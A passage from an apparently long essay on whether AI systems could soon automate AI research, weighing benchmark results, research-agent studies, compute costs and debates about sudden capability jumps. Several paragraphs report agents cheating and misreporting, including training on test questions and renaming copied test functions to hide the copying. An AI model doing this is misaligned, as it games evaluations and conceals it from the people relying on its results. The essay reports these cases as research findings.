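Mathematics is the natural comparison, because AI systems have recently become extremely good at some of it. When Epoch released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 on a corrected version with 43 problems. Epoch then declared the set saturated, meaning it could no longer measure progress.

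Astra also got the best score on InnovationEval, but still fell short of a paper it had probably memorised. Its 97.6 per cent in mathematics is the share of problems solved, while GPT-5.6 Sol's 15 per cent is the share of an improvement achieved, so comparing the two doesn't show that AI research is far behind mathematics. An agent that achieved half of SDPO's gains would score 50 per cent with Epoch's formula, but zero if Epoch had graded it as right or wrong, like a mathematics problem.

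The tasks also differ. Each FrontierMath problem was selected in advance, stated exactly and known to have a definite answer, whereas an agent in InnovationEval had no guarantee that its approach would work. The mathematical equivalent would be to ask for a new theorem that specialists find interesting, which FrontierMath does not measure.

The gap between AI research and mathematics shrinks when the tasks are alike. Agents do well on AI engineering tasks with an automatic score and on mathematics problems with a checkable answer. They also struggle with long, loosely defined work in other sciences. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that no agent succeeded on PRBench, a test of whether agents can reproduce physics papers from start to finish. Agents do worse on many kinds of open-ended work than on work a computer can check, so the evidence that AI research in particular lags behind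 other fields is weak.

### The case that AI research will come early

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems may automate AI research before most other work. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and several well-known academics.

Chan and colleagues point out that AI research happens mainly on computers, so an agent can do most of it without waiting for a laboratory or a factory. It also has many clear measures of success. For example, an agent can change a training program, see whether the model improves and keep the change if it does. AI companies know their own work intimately, have unmatched data on it and have a strong commercial reason to automate it. Chan and colleagues also mention tentative extrapolations in which AI systems could automate months-long research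 projects by mid-2028.

Today's AI systems cheat on tasks and misreport their work, and GPT-6 fails at some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. But in some situations, AI systems are already better than experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed. If that ability carried over to an agent's own projects, it would help with the kind of judgement that was weak in the shadow evaluations.

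The point about clear measures is strong for engineering but weaker for open-ended research, where a question has no score until somebody decides what would count as an answer. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good data on which parts of AI research will remain hard to automate.

The point about data is more relevant to a catch-up jump. Published papers mostly describe what worked. A company's internal records could also contain the failed experiments, the changes of plan and the reasons for them, which an agent would need in order to learn when to give up on an idea. If the companies have barely used such records, AI's performance at open-ended research may be well below what available methods could achieve. If they already train on them, the poor results of 2026 came despite that training. The companies have not published enough for an outsider to know.

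The features that should make AI research easy to automate would also make any backlog quick to clear, but they do not establish that a backlog exists.

### Behind the available methods

In engineering, the backlog looks small. Laboratories and outside teams already let agents optimise whatever a computer can score, and the results are often as good as people's or better. Large gains may still come, but they would come from better models or more of the same effort.

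The experiments give only indirect evidence about open-ended research, because they all used general-purpose agents with fairly simple instructions. They measured P, the present level. Testing every existing Go program against professionals in 2014 would likewise have shown nothing about how well a neural network would play.

Some of the failures look fixable. The agents in the shadow evaluations still had money and time, and the AI reviewers had given them a list of their mistakes. A person in that position would need better habits more than greater intelligence. Occasional successes also suggest that the failures can be fixed. *ResearchGym* (2026) gave a GPT-5 agent five research tasks, with three tries at each and up to 24 hours per try. The agent improved on the methods it started from in only one of the 15 runs, but in that run it beat the human solution from a paper that a leading conference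 had singled out for distinction. A model that succeeds once in 15 tries may be able to learn to succeed more often.

But the easy fixes have mostly failed. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents how long to explore and encouraged them to use the rest of their budget, and the agents did neither. To test whether the scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools and keeps it working) was at fault, they repeated one of the two studies with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Nearly every failure recurred. Zhang and colleagues reran the eight topics that needed graphics processors on a more powerful one and ruled out computing power as the bottleneck. Epoch's test removed the need for a new idea, and the agents still fell short.

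These results are evidence against a backlog that better instructions or a bigger budget could release. They are much weaker evidence against a backlog that only new training could release, because none of these teams trained a model for open-ended research. The leaders of the shadow evaluations also leave this possibility open, and they plan to repeat the evaluations regularly to see how quickly targeted training and better scaffolds overcome the failures.

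Premise 2 is therefore doubtful for engineering and unproven for open-ended research. The experiments show that a method would have to teach an agent when to distrust a negative result, when to start again and when a question has an answer. Unlike Go, research has no rules that determine who has won, and an agent trained on the scores of AI reviewers could do well by writing papers like those in ResearchArena.

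## Which methods could close the gap

Deep learning gave Go programs a way to learn, and the game's rules supplied exact results to learn from. A comparable method for AI research would also need feedback. Researchers have tried fixed scores, the performance of newly trained models, records of past experiments and reviewers' opinions as sources of feedback.

### Search against a fixed score

The simplest approach does not change the AI system that does the research. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described leaving a program called autoresearch running for about two days. In autoresearch, an agent starts with working code that trains a small language model. It changes the code, runs the training and checks the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The agent keeps the change if the loss has fallen, then tries another.

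Karpathy ran this loop on nanochat, his small language model project. The agent found about 20 improvements, and all of them also worked on a model with twice as many layers. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, works on a population of programs through a process that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares to natural selection. A language model makes altered copies of some of the better programs, and an evaluator, which the user normally provides, scores the copies. The user also writes instructions and supplies the first program, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). Only correct programs with high scores go back into the population, although the system also preserves some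 variety, for example in the programs' length.

AlphaEvolve has improved on the best known results for several mathematical problems. Google DeepMind has also reported that AlphaEvolve sped up a calculation used in training the company's Gemini models, which shortened the training by about 1 per cent. The method is publicly known, and an open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

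Autoresearch and AlphaEvolve improve the program they are working on, but the language model that proposes the changes stays the same. Neither system therefore becomes a better researcher as it runs, unlike AlphaGo, which became a better player through self-play.

Automated search also depends on somebody choosing the right score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes scientists who worked with AlphaEvolve on mathematical discovery. They spent many months finding constraints they had not thought to state and adjusting the goal until the system produced valid solutions. People did this work, which is much of what makes research open-ended. Automated search is therefore strongest on engineering problems with a clear score, where the backlog already looks small.

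### Training agents on research tasks

A laboratory could instead train the agent itself. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Chan and colleagues point out that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on this kind of feedback, and that nobody knows how widely the approach will work. They consider AI research a promising case.

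*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is an example of what the training tasks could look like. It gave each agent a base model (one with no post-training), ten hours, one graphics processor and internet access. The agent had to raise the model's score on a single test, such as school mathematics, coding or health advice. Four base models and seven tests made 28 tasks. The benchmark was built to measure agents, but the score at the end of each run could also serve as a reward in training.

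The base models averaged 7.5 per cent. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2 per cent, while the developers' own refined versions averaged 51.1 per cent. Agents sometimes did better than the developers on a narrow target. One raised Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89 per cent on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67 per cent for Google's version, although Google wanted its model to be good at everything. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached an average of 36.2 per cent, according to *TrainExplorer* (2026).

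The early gains are easier than they look, because base models often lose marks for answering in the wrong format. With a few worked examples in the prompt and a simpler format, they averaged 18.1 per cent without any training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 per cent fairly easily. They thought approaching 50 per cent would probably take harder techniques, such as reinforcement learning or learning from a stronger model.

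Agents also cheat to raise the score, which is a serious flaw if it is used as a reward. Some trained their models on the test questions, and one submitted a model that the model's own developer had already refined. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average score but also the most violations, with 12 in 84 runs. In one case it renamed the functions in copied test problems, which made the copying harder to spot. An AI judge checked for cheating, and any run it caught received only the base model's score. Reinforcement learning with this score would reward any cheating the judge missed.

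Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, trained models for this kind of work, though by imitation. They turned datasets from research papers and an existing evaluation platform into 281 tasks. Leading AI models then attempted the tasks for up to five hours at a time, with extra guidance on common mistakes. Gao and colleagues discarded runs that involved cheating or repeated bad habits, or that failed to improve the model, and kept 324.

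They then trained two smaller Qwen models to imitate those runs. The larger model's score on PostTrainBench rose from 13.1 to 30.0 per cent, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8 under the same conditions. A few hundred good examples can evidently teach a model a lot about post-training. But 30 per cent is about where Rank and colleagues expected the easy gains to end, and imitation mainly passes on skills that the leading models already have.

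Gao and colleagues trained an agent by imitation, much as AlphaGo was first trained to imitate strong players. Reinforcement learning, the equivalent of AlphaGo's later self-play, could in principle take an agent beyond the models it had imitated.

### Predicting which ideas will work

An agent with better judgement about which experiments to run would need fewer of them. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether models can learn this judgement. They showed models pairs of competing ideas from AI papers, without the results, and asked which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. One pair was two methods for getting a chatbot to break its rules.

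They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others. Every test pair included at least one idea published after the model's original training data ended. The system could look up older papers. It answered each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and inconsistent answers counted as wrong.

GPT-4.1 got 51.9 per cent right before the extra training, even with the older papers to consult, and 77.0 per cent afterwards. The same training raised the much older GPT-3.5 only from 45.0 to 53.7 per cent, so the method seems to need a fairly capable model to start with.

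Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 specialists in language processing to judge 45 of the pairs, with five voting on each. The specialists got 48.9 per cent right and the system got 64.4 per cent, a difference of seven pairs. Counting only the best specialist on each topic raises the human score to 60.0 per cent, two pairs behind the system, but choosing the best specialists after seeing the results inflates this score. Forty-five pairs are too few to establish how much better the system is than experts.

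Ideas from published papers may also be easier to judge than ideas in general, since papers mostly report methods that worked. Wen and colleagues therefore tested the system on 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for another study. It got 21 right, or 63.6 per cent. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time, so the result is encouraging but not strong evidence.

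A later study, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), found that small models with this kind of training could match or beat the leading general-purpose ones. It proposes using such a model's predictions as a reward for research agents. Feedback would then take very little compute, but an agent could also learn to write ideas that the predictor rates highly but that don't work.

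Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied work closer to a laboratory's daily routine in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. They collected 2,653 real experiments from nine research set-ups, covering initial training, post-training and running finished models. In five of these set-ups, they asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the results of experiments it had not seen, with and without records of earlier experiments in its prompt.

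The records raised the average match between the predicted order and the real one from 0.51 to 0.77, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. When the model chose three of sixteen candidate experiments to run, the records cut the loss from missing the best candidate by an average of 58 per cent. In a search like Karpathy's, limited to 24 experiments, starting with records from the same set-up made the best improvement 15.8 per cent larger, compared with 11.6 per cent for records from other set-ups.

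Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models in one set-up, and the weakest model with experiment records predicted better than the strongest without them. Telling a model to think for longer made little difference. These results make the AI companies' internal records look more valuable, since a large company has records of far more experiments than Wang and colleagues could collect.

A person or an AI still has to propose the experiments. Most of these experiments were changes to the training of fairly small models, with a known starting point and an agreed measure of success. Ranking such changes is a useful part of research judgement, but an agent also has to decide which question to work on and when to abandon it.

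### Complete research pipelines

The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI, uses language models to propose ideas, write the code, run the experiments, write a paper and review it. One of its papers passed the first round of review at a workshop of the ICLR conference.

The workshop accepted about 70 per cent of submissions, far more than the main conference. Wen and colleagues add that the developers began with 256 candidate papers and picked three by hand to submit, because AI judges were often unreliable. Reviewers accepted one of the three, when on average they would have accepted about two of three ordinary submissions. The system could clearly take a project from an idea to a finished paper, but people judged which papers were good.

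Anthropic's automated alignment researchers had a clearer target. In an early version that Jack Clark describes in *Automating AI Research*, a researcher gave a team of agents a direction to explore on a problem in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents then worked on their own and beat a method that Anthropic's staff had designed. Clark, a co-founder of the company, notes that the experiment was small and that the agents' methods did not yet carry over to a production model.

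These agents may have got the better result because they had a score to improve, whereas The AI Scientist depended on a reviewer's opinion of a paper. Joining the steps of research into a pipeline saves human effort, but it does not create a new source of feedback. If the pipeline ends with an unreliable judge, somebody still has to read the many papers it produces.

### What feedback costs

A computer can play a game of Go against itself with little computation, and the rules give an exact result, whereas an AI experiment takes hours of work by expensive processors. Epoch gave each agent in its InnovationEval test 3,000 GPU-hours, enough for 300 PostTrainBench runs at 10 GPU-hours each, which is what one run can use. Many experiments need more than 10. The last three rows below show the computing time that Wang and colleagues report divided by the number of experiments.

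| Type of experiment | GPU-hours each | Number that 3,000 GPU-hours would buy |
|---|---|---|
| One PostTrainBench run | 10 | 300 |
| Making a finished model run faster | 16 | 187 |
| Average of all 2,653 experiments | 65 | 46 |
| Reinforcement learning for coding | 407 | 7 |

AlphaGo's value network was trained using 30 million games of self-play, or 100,000 for every experiment in the first row. AlphaGo Zero also played millions of games against itself.

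Experiments are also noisy. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5 per cent on the function-calling test with a standard deviation of 40.8, so one good run is weak evidence that its approach was sound. Averaging repeated runs reduces random error only by the square root of their number. An agent therefore has to test each idea four times to halve the error, which means 300 experiments can test only 75 ideas. A single game of Go is also weak evidence of which player is stronger, but playing another takes almost no compute.

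A result from one set-up may also not hold in another. Karpathy's improvements carried over to a larger model, but Wang and colleagues describe a change that did not transfer. They used a simple statistical method, which predicted that altering an optimiser called Muon would help because similar changes had mostly helped in other set-ups. Nanochat already used Muon, however, and the alteration made it worse. Chan and colleagues note that cheap experiments may also reveal little about what works in the largest models.

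However, the comparison with Go exaggerates the difficulty, partly because a rich company could buy a great deal of feedback. Thirty million runs of 10 GPU-hours each would take 300 million GPU-hours, or about 34,000 GPUs working for a year. At the rental price of $2.50 to $3 per GPU-hour that Rank and colleagues use, this would cost $750 million to $900 million, plus the cost of running the agents. At 65 GPU-hours per run, the bill would be $5 billion to $6 billion.

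An agent may also need far fewer examples than AlphaGo did. AlphaGo Zero began with random play, but a language model has already learned a lot about AI research from what people have written. Gao and colleagues got a large improvement from 324 runs, and Wang and colleagues got better predictions using 34 to 536 records per set-up. These results suggest that millions of experiments may be unnecessary, though neither shows that an agent could learn open-ended research from so few examples.

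Spending more money cannot eliminate all of the delay. A company can run thousands of ten-hour experiments at once, but if an agent has to learn from one round before starting the next, a hundred rounds take about six weeks. That would still fit within the months that a catch-up jump allows. If each experiment lasted a week, a hundred rounds would take almost two years.

### Whether the import has already happened

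The obvious candidate for an imported method is the general-purpose language model, which AI researchers already use. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that nearly every part of the company uses AI assistance, and Google as saying that AI has a role in almost all of its coding work. These models have improved quickly at some research tasks without any special-purpose methods. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small language model. Clark reports that the average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 16.5 times in November and 52 times in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to make the program four times faster.

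Using a general model in a field is different from adapting it to that field, as AlphaGo's developers did when they trained a type of network borrowed from another field to play Go. The best way to find out whether today's models have unused potential is to keep the same model and change only its tools, its information or its training. If it then does much better, it could have reached that level earlier with the same change.

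PostTrainBench has become a convenient place to test such methods. *ANDES* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a tool for writing training data. The agent describes a skill, and the tool produces questions and answers, corrects them and reports how repetitive they are, so the agent can adjust its next request. Agents also tend to stay with the first approach they think of and to change several things at once, so they can't tell what helped. *TrainExplorer* offers the agent strategies drawn from more than 300 papers and makes it change one component at a time.

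| Model | What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | OpenAI's own agent software replaced an open-source alternative | PostTrainBench | 7.7% | 19.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | Custom agent software | PostTrainBench | 7.5% | 21.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | Custom agent software and the data-writing tool | PostTrainBench | 7.5% | 33.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | TrainExplorer | PostTrainBench | 31.7% | 39.0% |
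| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Training on 324 successful runs | PostTrainBench | 13.1% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Training on 6,000 pairs of ideas | Correct predictions | 51.9% | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Records of earlier experiments | Match with the true order | 0.51 | 0.77 |

Several of these gains are very large, but the largest began from a very low score. The base models score 7.5 per cent without any modification, so GLM-4.7 had achieved practically nothing when it got the same score with the open-source software. The data-writing tool also uses its own language models, so part of the gain may come from their knowledge rather than the agent's skill.

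Rank and colleagues report that Anthropic's models went from 9.9 to 23.2 per cent on PostTrainBench in about six months, which is about 27 points a year. At that rate, the tools gave GLM-4.7 about a year of progress and TrainExplorer gave GLM-5.2 about three months. But a catch-up jump is a jump in the best performance in the field. Zhao and colleagues beat the best agent in their comparison, Claude Opus 4.7, by 4.8 points, or about two months of progress, and TrainExplorer beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.8 points, or about five weeks. These conversions could easily be off by a factor of two, because the trend rests on very few models.

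Better tools might still improve the results of the strongest models. AutoTrainess raised GPT-5.4's score from 19.0 to 26.9 per cent, so the gains are not confined to weak models. If similar software and specialised training took the best available model from the high thirties to above 50 per cent without changing the underlying model, that would be good evidence of a substantial backlog in post-training work.

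Evidence about open-ended research would have to come from something like the shadow evaluations. Researchers could give the same underlying model the same unpublished questions before and after training it on records of real projects, and have experts grade the papers without knowing which version of the model wrote them. If the papers went from clear rejections to acceptances, that would show that the model's earlier training had held it back. TrainExplorer offers a small hint that this could work. The agents in the shadow evaluations never fundamentally changed course, even when told to explore. TrainExplorer's agent had a score to guide it, but it switched strategy 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 9.5 per cent for the same model in ordinary agent software.

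Clark argues that AI systems may not need to master open-ended research to advance the field. He thinks most progress comes from making a working system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that ideas as important as the transformer (the design behind modern language models) appear only occasionally. If so, methods that work only where results can be scored could automate a large part of AI research. But finding out why a bigger system broke can take the same judgement that agents lacked when a promising experiment gave poor results. Clark also expects AI systems without original ideas to advance more slowly than systems that have them.

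## Whether the laboratories' attention rules out a jump

The companies with the most capable AI systems have made automating their own research an explicit goal, which makes AI research in 2026 nearly the opposite of Go before AlphaGo. Premise 3 of the argument for a catch-up jump is that nobody is already closing the gap in small steps. That premise is false if the laboratories have already made the easy gains through the attention (people, money, computing power and data) they devote to the task.

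### How much attention AI research gets

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In autumn 2025 it said it wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached this goal and is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI judged its success by its own metrics.

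At the start of 2026, the typical OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth were each using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that would be more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year, though OpenAI presumably runs its own models for less than it charges customers. The company counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

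Before June, OpenAI's research agents ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 hours for every hour of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures running time, so five agents that spend an hour repeating one another's mistakes add five hours to the total. According to OpenAI, by June the top 1% of daily users inside the company regularly ran enough agents at once to use more than 60 hours of agent work in a day.

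Anthropic has similar ambitions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company thinks AI systems could do most of the work of developing AI while people still set the direction. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 100,000.

Competition between the laboratories is intense too. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale of general ability, GPT-4 held first place for about a year. But since it lost the lead in February 2024, first place has changed hands 17 times, and the leading model has typically kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

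The agents do much more of some parts of the research process than others. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analysing them and communicating the results. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, technical help and experiment monitoring notably so, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale a system up.

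The planning figure is weak evidence that the laboratories are neglecting research judgement, because OpenAI measured how much text the agents wrote. A decision to drop a project takes a sentence, while the program that tested it may take thousands of lines. Planning would be a small share of the text even if agents made every decision.

All these figures also measure how much the company uses its agents, not how much it does to make them better researchers. A laboratory could spend a lot of money running agents trained mainly to write software for customers. But heavy use does give the company a strong reason to improve the agents and a constant supply of examples of their failures.

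### How attention smooths progress

When many people want AI systems to do a job, they start using them while the systems are still bad at it. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers took these problems to coding agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. An agent that can repair an experiment but cannot design one is already useful. Its users find out what it does badly, and its developers fix the easiest problems first. Each version is a little better than the last, so by the time an agent can do the whole job, people have already gained most of the benefit from earlier versions.

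Neglect breaks this cycle, and a simple model shows how much difference that makes. Suppose that the level existing methods could reach in a field rises by m points a year, while actual performance rises by only p points because few people are working on it. After T years the backlog is (m − p) × T points. Dividing by p expresses it in years of earlier progress:

size of possible jump = T × (m ÷ p − 1)

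If potential rises three times as fast as performance for four years, the backlog is worth eight years. In a crowded field, potential might rise only 1.2 times as fast as performance, and a rival might notice any gap within six months. The backlog would then be worth a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. These numbers are invented, but the formula shows that attention shrinks the backlog both by narrowing the difference between the two rates and by shortening the time for which any gap can grow.

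The model assumes that potential rises steadily. But a new invention can raise it suddenly, and earlier work on the old methods would not have captured those gains. The overall trend may still be smooth if inventions are frequent and each is modest. Computer chips improved steadily for decades, even though engineers repeatedly reached the limits of one technique for shrinking transistors and had to find another.

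### Where a field begins and ends

Whether a field counts as crowded depends on where one draws its boundary, as a commenter on the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky argued. Small start-ups sometimes succeed where large companies that badly wanted the profits failed. Anyone who believes that crowding smooths progress can reply that nobody else was working on the start-up's exact problem. Similarly, few people were building aeroplanes when the Wright brothers flew, but many were working on flight if one counts balloons and airships. If a small group automated AI research with some unexpected "technology X", a defender of smooth progress could say afterwards that technology X had been uncrowded, but a theory that can explain any outcome in this way is no use for forecasting.

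Christiano answered in terms of the task rather than the technique. He said he would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the best existing one at something people care about a lot, even if the task was as broad as making money. He allowed that this does happen, but said it accounts for a minority of progress. Start-ups that make fast and unpredictable technical progress looked rare to him, and he thought they contributed a very small share of the total.

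This answer does keep his theory from being empty, if one names the task before seeing the result. Improving AI is an obvious task to name, and it is extremely crowded. But it also turns his rule into a claim about probability. If uncrowded technologies sometimes overtake the best existing ones, crowding around a task makes a jump less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Another participant suggested testing the theory on start-ups as a group. If start-ups earned an average return of 100 per cent while the rest of the economy earned 5, large companies would be missing something. If they averaged 10 per cent, a few great successes would be making up for many failures. The original commenter replied that expected progress can be smooth even when actual progress is not. If a breakthrough worth ten years of ordinary progress had a one-in-ten chance of arriving each year, a forecaster would expect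 one extra year of progress annually. But most years would bring no extra progress, and then ten years' worth would arrive at once.

The discussion ended closer to agreement than it began. Broad fields progress more smoothly than narrow ones because the surprises in their many parts average out. In a field with a hundred equally important parts, making one part five times better could raise the average by only 4 per cent. The commenter accepted this but doubted that the parts are equally important. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, might look like a small advance in an average over all military technology, yet its effect was enormous.

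Some parts of AI research matter much more than others, and their relative importance is changing. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main limit on progress. Knowing when to distrust a negative result could be one of these tasks. Laboratories may have given it far less attention than writing code, and an improvement in it would matter more once agents did everything else.

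Even so, a company that wants the whole task done has good reason to move people to whichever part is holding it back, and nobody had that reason in Go. Somebody will therefore look at the neglected part, but they may not find a way to train an agent for it, and the experiments described above leave open whether one exists.

### Whether everyone is working on the wrong approach

Before 2012, many able computer vision researchers overlooked the approach that worked. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain for clues about future AI, argues that something similar is happening now on a far larger scale. He thinks large language models will never be able to found a company and build it into a large business without human help, whatever their developers add to them. He expects a different kind of AI to do so, one built around a "simple(ish) core of intelligence"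 that nobody has yet discovered.

His main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, which he describes as more or less a single learning algorithm repeated in about 100 million similar units. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet humans used this one design, which evolved on the African savannah, to invent farming, computers and rockets. An algorithm that can do such things therefore exists, and nobody knows how it works.

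Byrnes responds to the objection that someone would have found such a breakthrough by now. He concedes that valuable technologies seldom have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he gives some examples, including wheels on suitcases and a redesigned baseball bat that appeared in 2025. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics with a million-dollar prize. A proof could still be short, since many proofs look simple once someone has found them.

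Byrnes guesses that going from the first impressive version of the new AI to one far better than people at nearly everything would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. AI 2027, a detailed forecast of how advanced AI might arrive, puts the same stretch at millions of person-years with language models. Byrnes estimates the elapsed time at two years or less, and thinks the change could possibly happen within a single training run. He also thinks one gaming graphics processor could be enough to train a system as capable as a person.

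He explains the difference with a rough formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving further

People who expect language models to improve explosively think the difficulty of further progress will rise steeply, but that the research effort supplied by AI systems will grow even faster. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low once somebody finds the right algorithm, so a small team could make very fast progress without help from AI.

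If Byrnes is right, the usual early warnings would be missing. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, while their successor would have to learn for itself, as AlphaZero did. Byrnes thinks most of the work would come before the successor could do anything that language models can't. Until then it would attract little money or notice, because language models can already do so much. On this view, the attention that language models get does not make their successor's arrival more gradual, and it helps keep the successor obscure by raising the standard for what counts as impressive.

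One critic replied that a weaker version of the new method would come first, because nobody would copy the brain's algorithm at full efficiency on the first attempt. Developers might combine this weaker version with language models, which would blend it into the existing trend. They would also try it on very large computers long before it could run on a gaming processor, so somebody would automate big parts of AI research with a huge cluster more than a year before a small team could do it cheaply. The critic added that a simple core does not guarantee quick development. A guide of about 30 pages could explain the core of modern language models, but they took many years to reach their present level.

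Another participant argued that evolution can only build on changes that are useful at the time, so if it found the brain's algorithm one step at a time, engineers should also find useful partial versions. A third participant answered that engineers may not follow the same order. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place, even though the engine's inventors developed it from cruder engines that did work.

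Byrnes accepts that early versions will be worse than language models, but he expects them to be so much worse that nobody will find them useful, and he expects the remaining work to be quick. His comparison with AlphaZero gives him less support than he needs. The critic estimated that going from a skilled human level at Go to a strongly superhuman one takes roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing power, which is a large increase for a system already using a big cluster. Byrnes also compared language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. The critic replied that language models would then automate a good deal of human work before the new method arrived, and that vast computing resources would be available to the new method when it did.

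The critics have the better case about what usually happens, and Byrnes's figure of 30 person-years is a guess. He is still right that attention to language models cannot use up the gains from a method that nobody has found. But his scenario is only loosely related to a catch-up jump. Today's AI systems are not lagging behind a method that already exists, as Go programs lagged behind neural networks in 2014. People haven't neglected the search for the new method either, since by his own account they have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. The new AI would also become good at everything at about the same time, including AI research. Byrnes thinks it is probably 5 to 25 years away.

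### Surges of attention

Even a crowded field can soon look neglected in retrospect if attention to it grows fast enough. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicts that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Nearly all of the new workers would be AI agents.

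A laboratory where 2,000 people have worked for five years has put in 10,000 person-years of effort. If it then ran 100,000 agents for a year, each as good as a person, that year would add ten times as much effort as all the previous years combined. Christiano said in 2021 that a surge in spending of the same proportion would move him towards Yudkowsky's view.

But a laboratory can only have 100,000 agents as good as its researchers if AI systems have already become very good at research. The surge would follow that improvement, so it can't explain it. Running more of the agents of 2026 mostly produces more of the work that agents already do well, and OpenAI doesn't expect the pace of its research to rise as fast as its use of agents. The agents would also have to share the processors. If 100,000 agents had the computing power that 2,000 people used to have, each would get a fiftieth of a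 person's share for its experiments.

How much a surge achieves depends on how many easy gains are left, and Hyperdimensional gives arguments on both sides. Sceptics point to diminishing returns, since ten times as much computing power might raise a system's reliability from 90 to 99 per cent, but the next tenfold increase only raises it to 99.9. Optimists answer that better algorithms keep greatly reducing the computing power needed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that human researchers at a single laboratory find enough improvements each year to make the same computing power about four times as effective. If so, a much bigger workforce might find them faster. But that would speed up AI progress in general, whether or not AI research had been a lagging domain.

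A narrow surge would be more plausible. Suppose a small experiment showed that training on records of failed projects makes agents much better at choosing what to try next. A big laboratory could put thousands of processors on the idea almost at once. OpenAI shifted computing power this quickly in August, when it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing power that its reinforcement learning teams gave to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the computing power they gave to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall.

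Christiano expected large fields to notice a promising method before it overtook the old one, but the time between the two can be short when a company already has the processors and staff to develop it. Computer Go took years to attract a large team, while a laboratory in 2026 could assign one to a promising method within a week.

The August episode also bears on Christiano's scenario in which people refuse to use AI for AI research and then become willing. A restriction could create a backlog of unused methods if research on them continued, but it would have to cover most of the field and last much longer than OpenAI's restrictions did. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for only two weeks, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes that limits on one model may move computing power to other research.

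### A jump in a crowded field

Language models provide a test of whether progress can jump in a crowded field. In September 2024, when several rich companies were competing for the lead, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early "reasoning model", meaning one that works through a problem step by step before it answers. OpenAI and its rivals developed such models partly through reinforcement learning.

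On the September 2026 edition of Epoch AI's index, the best model before o1-preview was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130.0 in June 2024. GPT-4 had scored 126.2 in March 2023, so the top score had been rising by only 3.0 points a year. Less than three months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview scored 135.8. AI Impacts' recipe for measuring jumps gives:

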